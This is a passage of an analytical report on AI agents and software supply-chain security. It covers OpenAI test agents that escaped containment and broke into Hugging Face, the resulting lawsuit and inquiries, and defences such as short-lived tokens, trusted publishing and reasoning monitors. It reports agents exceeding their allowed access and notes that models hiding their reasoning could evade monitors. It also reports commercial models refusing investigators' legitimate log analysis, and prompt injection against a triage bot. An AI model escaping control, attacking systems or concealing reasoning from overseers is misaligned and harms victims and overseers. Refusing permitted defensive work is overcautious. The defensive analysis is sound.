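AI helped Hugging Face spot the attack on it and analyse the logs, but the first commercial models the company tried refused to help because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from a real one. Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming security. Schneier concludes that export controls, restricted access and pauses are all futile, and that the US government should promise not to ban models with strong cyber abilities.

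Schneier's argument about access is stronger than his argument that restrictions are futile. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which shows that a company can help known defenders without opening a model to everybody. A restriction that delays attackers by a few months is also useful if defenders spend those months fixing flaws. Schneier is right that many defenders won't, especially small projects that haven't been invited into such a programme.

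OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants organisations to improve their security "with unprecedented speed", according to Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI*. Gizmodo suggests he may be right that AI attackers are beating human defenders. That is a reason for defenders to use AI, but it doesn't show what happens when they do.

In software supply chains, a lot depends on how quickly fixes spread. Suppose an AI model can find a flaw in a library for $50, whether the maintainer or an attacker runs it. If the maintainer runs it before publishing, she can fix the flaw before an attacker sees it. If the flawed version is already out, she can fix it in an hour, but thousands of projects then have to install the new version, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't. Telling everyone to update immediately would get fixes installed sooner but would also spread a malicious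 release faster.

Mira would also have to check her old code again whenever a better model appears because, as Schneier points out, newer models will attack software that older models wrote. Large companies can pay for this and may come out ahead. Unpaid maintainers probably won't come out ahead unless somebody else pays, and large companies depend on the code these maintainers write.

### Who is liable when nobody intended the attack?

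According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly broke into Hugging Face this way would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. But prosecutors generally have to show that someone meant to access a computer without permission, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did.

Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could rely on a provision covering someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world might count as reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must be intentional, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system gains access.

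Schneier asks why OpenAI hasn't faced charges and how its case differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread through university and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld the conviction of the worm's creator, Robert Morris, in 1991. Cohen and colleagues also cite the worm because it did its damage without further direction. An important difference is that Morris deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI set up a test that was supposed to keep its agents in.

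An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 tells the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers illegally. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. Britain has a similar problem. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause this kind of harm.

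Civil claims look easier. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say victims would most likely sue for negligence and would have to show that the company failed to prevent foreseeable harm. Each new incident makes foreseeability easier to argue, as does Toner's remark that AI developers had long expected something like this.

### The lawsuit and the official inquiries

California's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids the question of intent to hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair business practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had got out.

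IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* also reports new allegations from the complaint, including that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public. One alleged incident involved RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language. IBTimes UK stresses that the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks and that no court has tested the claims. In another alleged incident, on 20 September, OpenAI noticed an escaped agent within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours.

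OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a fair complaint about unequal treatment but a weaker defence against the charge itself, because a problem that every lab knows about is foreseeable.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he challenges. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting every misled user could produce a far larger sum. In either case, court-ordered changes to testing would probably matter more.

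Members of Congress are mostly asking for information that OpenAI hasn't published:

- Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee oversees disaster management, opened an investigation in September, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. He called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" and accused it of leaving important details out of its technical report, according to CyberScoop. He set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions.
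- Senator Richard Blumenthal asked separately about earlier containment failures and the limits on outside investigators, TechSpot reports.
- Representative Greg Casar called OpenAI's reply to his own questions "insufficient" because the company hadn't released the logs.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's technical report also leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents. The prompt could matter in court because it would show what OpenAI told the agents they could attack.

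Regulators can demand such records. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after Alabama and other states had written to the company (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, began its own investigation over the summer and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plans to subpoena other organisations later. The FTC is looking for possible violations of that law, so its case, like California's, could depend on what the companies promised the public about safety.

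## What stops these attacks?

A malicious package does most of its damage within hours, but lawsuits and investigations take months. Only open-source maintainers, the companies that run registries and dataset platforms, AI laboratories, and the victims' own security teams can act in time. Each has defences that would have stopped some of the documented attacks, but several attackers got past defences that were already in place.

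### Maintainers: fewer rights and a person's approval

Read-only access for build workflows would have protected awesome-go from hackerbot-claw, but it would not have protected Trivy, where the stolen credential was a personal access token with much wider rights. Robinson also advises projects to separate the workflows that test outsiders' changes from those that publish releases. A similar separation at Trivy would have kept the token out of workflows that outsiders could start.

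At akri, Microsoft and Datadog, the bot started the workflow by posting a comment, which any GitHub user could do. A check on who was commenting would have stopped all three attacks. According to Sharma, Datadog's emergency fixes added this check and limited eight workflow files to read-only access.

In November 2025, GitHub announced that from 8 December the risky trigger `pull_request_target` would always take its workflow file from a project's default branch (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Until then, a stranger could aim a pull request at an old branch that still contained a flawed workflow, even if the maintainers had fixed the current one. The change didn't help projects whose current workflow was flawed, because the trigger still gives runs started by strangers access to the project's secrets. Hackerbot-claw broke into awesome-go and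 Trivy through such workflows less than three months after the change took effect.

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed the standard tool that copies a project's files onto the build machine so that it stops with an error if a workflow with this trigger tries to fetch code from a stranger's pull request. This would have blocked the attack on awesome-go and probably the one on Trivy. It would not have stopped the attack on akri, where a comment started the workflow, or the attacks that hid commands in the names of branches and files. GitHub also warns that a workflow can still fetch a stranger's code in other ways, and maintainers can turn the protection off.

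Robinson tells projects to pin outside components, which means naming an exact version by its cryptographic fingerprint. Workflows that had pinned trivy-action would have kept running the clean version in March 2026, when attackers redirected its version labels. But pinning also blocks automatic fixes, such as GitHub's July update for older versions of the checkout tool, which went only to workflows that follow a moving label. Andrea Griffiths, who writes a newsletter for developers, notes that pinned copies still need upgrading. Pinning therefore works best with a tool that proposes updates for a person to review.

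Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has also held workflow runs that it considers suspicious until someone with write access approves them on its website. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that this covers only public projects and that GitHub hasn't disclosed how it chooses which runs to hold. A thief with only an access token can't approve a run, because approval requires a web login. But a week after the feature appeared, an attacker used GitHub Actions to publish a malicious version of keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and the hold evidently didn't catch that run. It is unknown whether the hold reduced the damage of the November campaign, in which attackers altered workflows in thousands of projects.

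A stricter option is to list the people and events allowed to start a workflow. GitHub (2026) opened a preview of this in June for organisations and individual projects. The list doesn't stop an attacker who steals an approved maintainer's login, because the attacker gets the same rights.

### How long does a stolen token stay useful?

Suppose a thief copies one of Mira's publishing tokens at a random moment during its life, and needs a time *t* before using it. If the token lasts for a time *L*, the chance that it still works is

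1 − *t* ÷ *L*,

or zero if *t* is longer than *L*.

Mira might have a stored npm token that lasts 90 days, a login session that lasts two hours, or a credential from trusted publishing, npm's way to publish without a stored token. The trusted publishing credential expires within minutes, so we'll assume it lasts ten minutes.

The Trivy case gives two realistic delays between a token's theft and its use. Someone used the stolen token 19 minutes after hackerbot-claw's code ran, but if the other suspect account, MegaGame10418, stole it, the delay was about 27 hours. The first column shows an agent that recognises and uses the token within a minute.

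| Token | Used after 1 minute | Used after 19 minutes | Used after 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored token, 90 days | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| Login session, 2 hours | 99% | 84% | 0% |
| Trusted-publishing credential, 10 minutes | 90% | 0% | 0% |

A two-hour limit might therefore have protected Trivy, depending on who stole the token. It would very likely have protected Cline, where the attacker published the altered release 20 days after somebody planted the malicious bug report that probably led to the theft.

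Token expiry works against thieves who collect tokens and sort through them later, but an AI agent can sort them immediately. The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) makes a similar point about human thieves. The people who attacked the debug and chalk packages tricked a maintainer into giving up a password and a one-time code. The same trick could yield a two-hour session, which is long enough to upload malware.

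The example also slightly overstates the benefit of short lifetimes, because thefts don't happen at random moments. Malicious code on a build machine can take a credential as soon as it appears and wait for the next one. A bad release also stays up after the token that published it has expired. Mira therefore also needs to limit each token's permissions, ideally to one package, with a second person approving new versions.

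### Registries: trusting a workflow instead of a token

Trusted publishing removes the stored token. When the workflow that Mira named runs, GitHub issues a signed statement of the workflow's identity, and npm exchanges this for the short-lived credential. If Cline had used only this method, the attacker would have had no old token to publish with. GitHub has since removed one reason to keep such tokens by letting a package have several trusted workflows, such as one for stable releases and one for test versions.

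The weakness of trusted publishing is that anyone who can make the right workflow run can publish. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages this way. According to an early analysis, BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), a maintainer's account, probably stolen, was used to create branches that existed for about a minute or less. Each held a fake workflow with the same file name as the real one. npm checked the project and the file name but not the branch, so it accepted the packages. The packages had valid provenance, but anyone who inspected it could see that it named the temporary branches.

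Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attacker ran the publishing workflow from a side branch. An optional GitHub setting restricts publishing to chosen branches, and BoostSecurity infers from the attack that Red Hat hadn't used it. The attackers who broke into Nx in 2025 also ran its publishing workflow from a side branch. Trusted publishing alone would have kept the Nx attackers from stealing a long-lived npm token, but it might not have stopped them from publishing.

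Attackers who can change the main branch don't need a side branch. The keyv attacker pushed code directly to the main branch and released a worm that spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*. In September, someone with a maintainer's account rewrote the release workflow of a much smaller package, dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that this release had valid provenance too. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, called every step "an authorised action taken with a stolen key".

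With staged publishing, npm holds each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Nobody can approve a version until npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). BoostSecurity thinks staged publishing would have stopped the Red Hat attack. Maintainers have to turn it on, though, and it won't help if the attacker also controls the device that supplies the second factor.

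Trusted publishing also had a flaw. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes research Bloom Security published in October 2026. npm identified a trusted project by its name rather than by the permanent numbers GitHub gives every project and owner. If Mira renamed her GitHub account or deleted the project, her old name could become available. A stranger could then register it, create a project and workflow with the old names, and publish new versions of her library without stealing anything.

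Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 npm packages exposed to it, with over a million combined downloads a month. The most popular projects had some protection, because GitHub retires a project's name if people copied the project more than 100 times in the week before its owner's account was renamed or deleted. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce a fix until 2 October. An unused arrangement now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the project's permanent identity. It's unclear from GitHub's statement whether this also covers arrangements that maintainers had used before the fix. Bloom says npm's version for GitLab, another code host, has the same weakness. Maintainers can check that they still own every project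 on their list, but users can't easily tell which packages are affected because Bloom hasn't published their names.

Even with these flaws, trusted publishing is better than a 90-day token stored in a settings file. It moves the risk to the maintainer's GitHub account, which then needs at least as much protection as the npm account did.

### Removal and waiting

When prevention fails, the number of victims depends on how quickly the registry removes the malicious version. PyPI removed the first malicious version of Microsoft's agent-framework after 31 minutes in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked to push login-stealing*. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded a second malicious version, which PyPI removed after about eight minutes.

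Endor Labs' systems flagged the first version within three minutes. If PyPI had acted then, the likely number of downloads would have been about 14 instead of around 150. The second upload also shows that removing a version doesn't lock out the attacker, who could still publish to Microsoft's project. To address this problem, npm makes a high-impact account read-only for 72 hours after its owner changes the email address or uses a recovery code, InfoQ (2026) reports. This delay wouldn't affect a thief who publishes with a stolen token, because doing so requires neither step.

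Other removals took longer. Mythos 5's package stayed on PyPI for about an hour, the malicious Nx versions on npm for four to five hours, and Cline's altered release for about eight. A worm can also spread faster than packages can be removed one at a time. In August 2026, researchers saw 50 to 100 more packages compromised every few minutes. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that npm responded to an earlier wave by removing more than 500 packages and blocking uploads that contained known traces of the malware. This kind of blocking stops working once the attacker changes the code.

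Users can protect themselves from short-lived attacks by waiting to install new versions. Some installers have a setting that ignores any version younger than a chosen age. If Omar had set his to one day, he would have avoided the malicious versions of Nx, Cline and agent-framework. A one-day wait wouldn't have protected him from the XZ backdoor, which stayed undiscovered for about a month, and it might not have helped with trivy-action, where attackers redirected old version labels.

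Even if all users waited before installing new packages, security companies could still find malware because they install them on purpose, as they probably did with Mythos 5's. Their scanners can miss malware, though. The malicious code in dforge-mcp ran only when a user started the program, so a scanner that only installed the program would not have detected the code.

Waiting also delays security fixes, which matters more as AI makes it quicker to turn a published flaw into an attack. Omar could make an exception for urgent fixes, provided he checks that they are real. An automatic limit in the installer also applies when AI agents install packages. Bloom estimates from data on dozens of organisations that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, usually without any review.

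### Dataset platforms: nothing to steal where uploads open

The first flaw that OpenAI's agents used at Hugging Face was serious because the server that opened their dataset held production credentials. Elastic notes that the agents first tried to reach the cloud provider's service for machine credentials, but a list of permitted addresses stopped them. They read the machine's own files instead. If those files had contained no secrets, the agents would have had to find another way in.

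Because the second flaw let the agents run code, the platform would have needed to cut even an empty machine off from internal systems and, ideally, discard it after each dataset. Hugging Face has since tightened the rules on what can start in its clusters, and the new rules might have blocked the containers the agents created there.

Safer file formats help people who download models. Safetensors would stop an attack that hides instructions in a pickle file, but it would not have stopped the attack that used a fake OpenAI repository, where the attackers persuaded users to run a script. Scanning uploads might have caught that script, but the script fetched its real instructions from another website, so a scan of the repository alone would have covered only the first stage.

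Platforms can also search public files for leaked tokens and cancel them. This would have cut off OpenAI's agents from 14 user accounts that they used during the attack. It would probably only have slowed the agents, since they could have tried to open their own accounts. A program that searches only for tokens in their usual form could also miss some. OpenAI's timeline of the incident says the agent "reconstructed" the tokens, which suggests that they weren't in that form.

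### AI laboratories: stopping a test in time

The laboratory can act before anyone else against attacks that nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new barriers between test machines, the internet and the rest of the company's network, meant to keep an agent contained even if it breaks one of them. In July, a single package service was connected to both the internet and machines that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's incidents needed a simpler fix, because its test machines had an open internet connection by mistake.

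OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It hadn't run such monitoring on the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it after the fact, using monitors it had improved with what it learned from the incident. A model that concealed its reasoning would be harder to catch.

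An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In June, staff saw the suspicious activity and let the test continue. In July, responders began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours after the alert inside OpenAI's network. Under the new rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have shortened the July delay, and it might have ended the June run if someone had rated that alert as severe.

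There is reason to doubt that the rule works reliably. OpenAI published it on 26 August, and California's lawsuit alleges a two-hour delay in stopping a training run less than a month later. If the allegation is accurate, the company still had trouble with the last step, when a person has to stop expensive work despite having incomplete evidence.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. In Anthropic's replays, a model readily quit when given a way to do so without penalty, which supports this approach. Neither measure protects against agents run by criminals.

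### Defenders' own AI

Hugging Face used AI both to spot the July intrusion and to analyse the attack logs, but the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse them. The logs were full of real attack commands, which look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them.

Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. The analysis was quick enough to help with the response, though it probably wasn't perfect, since Hugging Face later corrected its first account of the flaws.

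AI companies face a trade-off that is hard to avoid when they filter requests about cyberattacks. If a filter lets through anyone who claims to be investigating an attack, criminals will lie to gain access, as GTG-1002's operators did when they posed as security testers. If it blocks everyone, it holds back defenders when they most need help, while attackers can use an open-weight model with no filter. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but it doesn't conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

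The best way to avoid refusing investigators is to check who is asking as well as what the request says, as OpenAI did when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack. Such programmes don't make the filters better at recognising investigators, so a company that hasn't applied before an attack could still be refused. A small company may not have the hardware to run a strong open model instead.

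AI can also help defenders recognise when an intruder is an AI agent. Elastic lists signs such as repeating a step that has already succeeded, or following a skilled move with a pointless command. It recommends using these signs only as supporting evidence and basing alerts on what the intruder does, such as collecting credentials, because that looks the same whether the intruder is a person or an agent.

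Attackers can exploit defensive AI, as they probably did with Cline's triage bot. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* points out that models resist planted instructions only some of the time. An AI reviewer should therefore also have few permissions, like the one at ambient-code.
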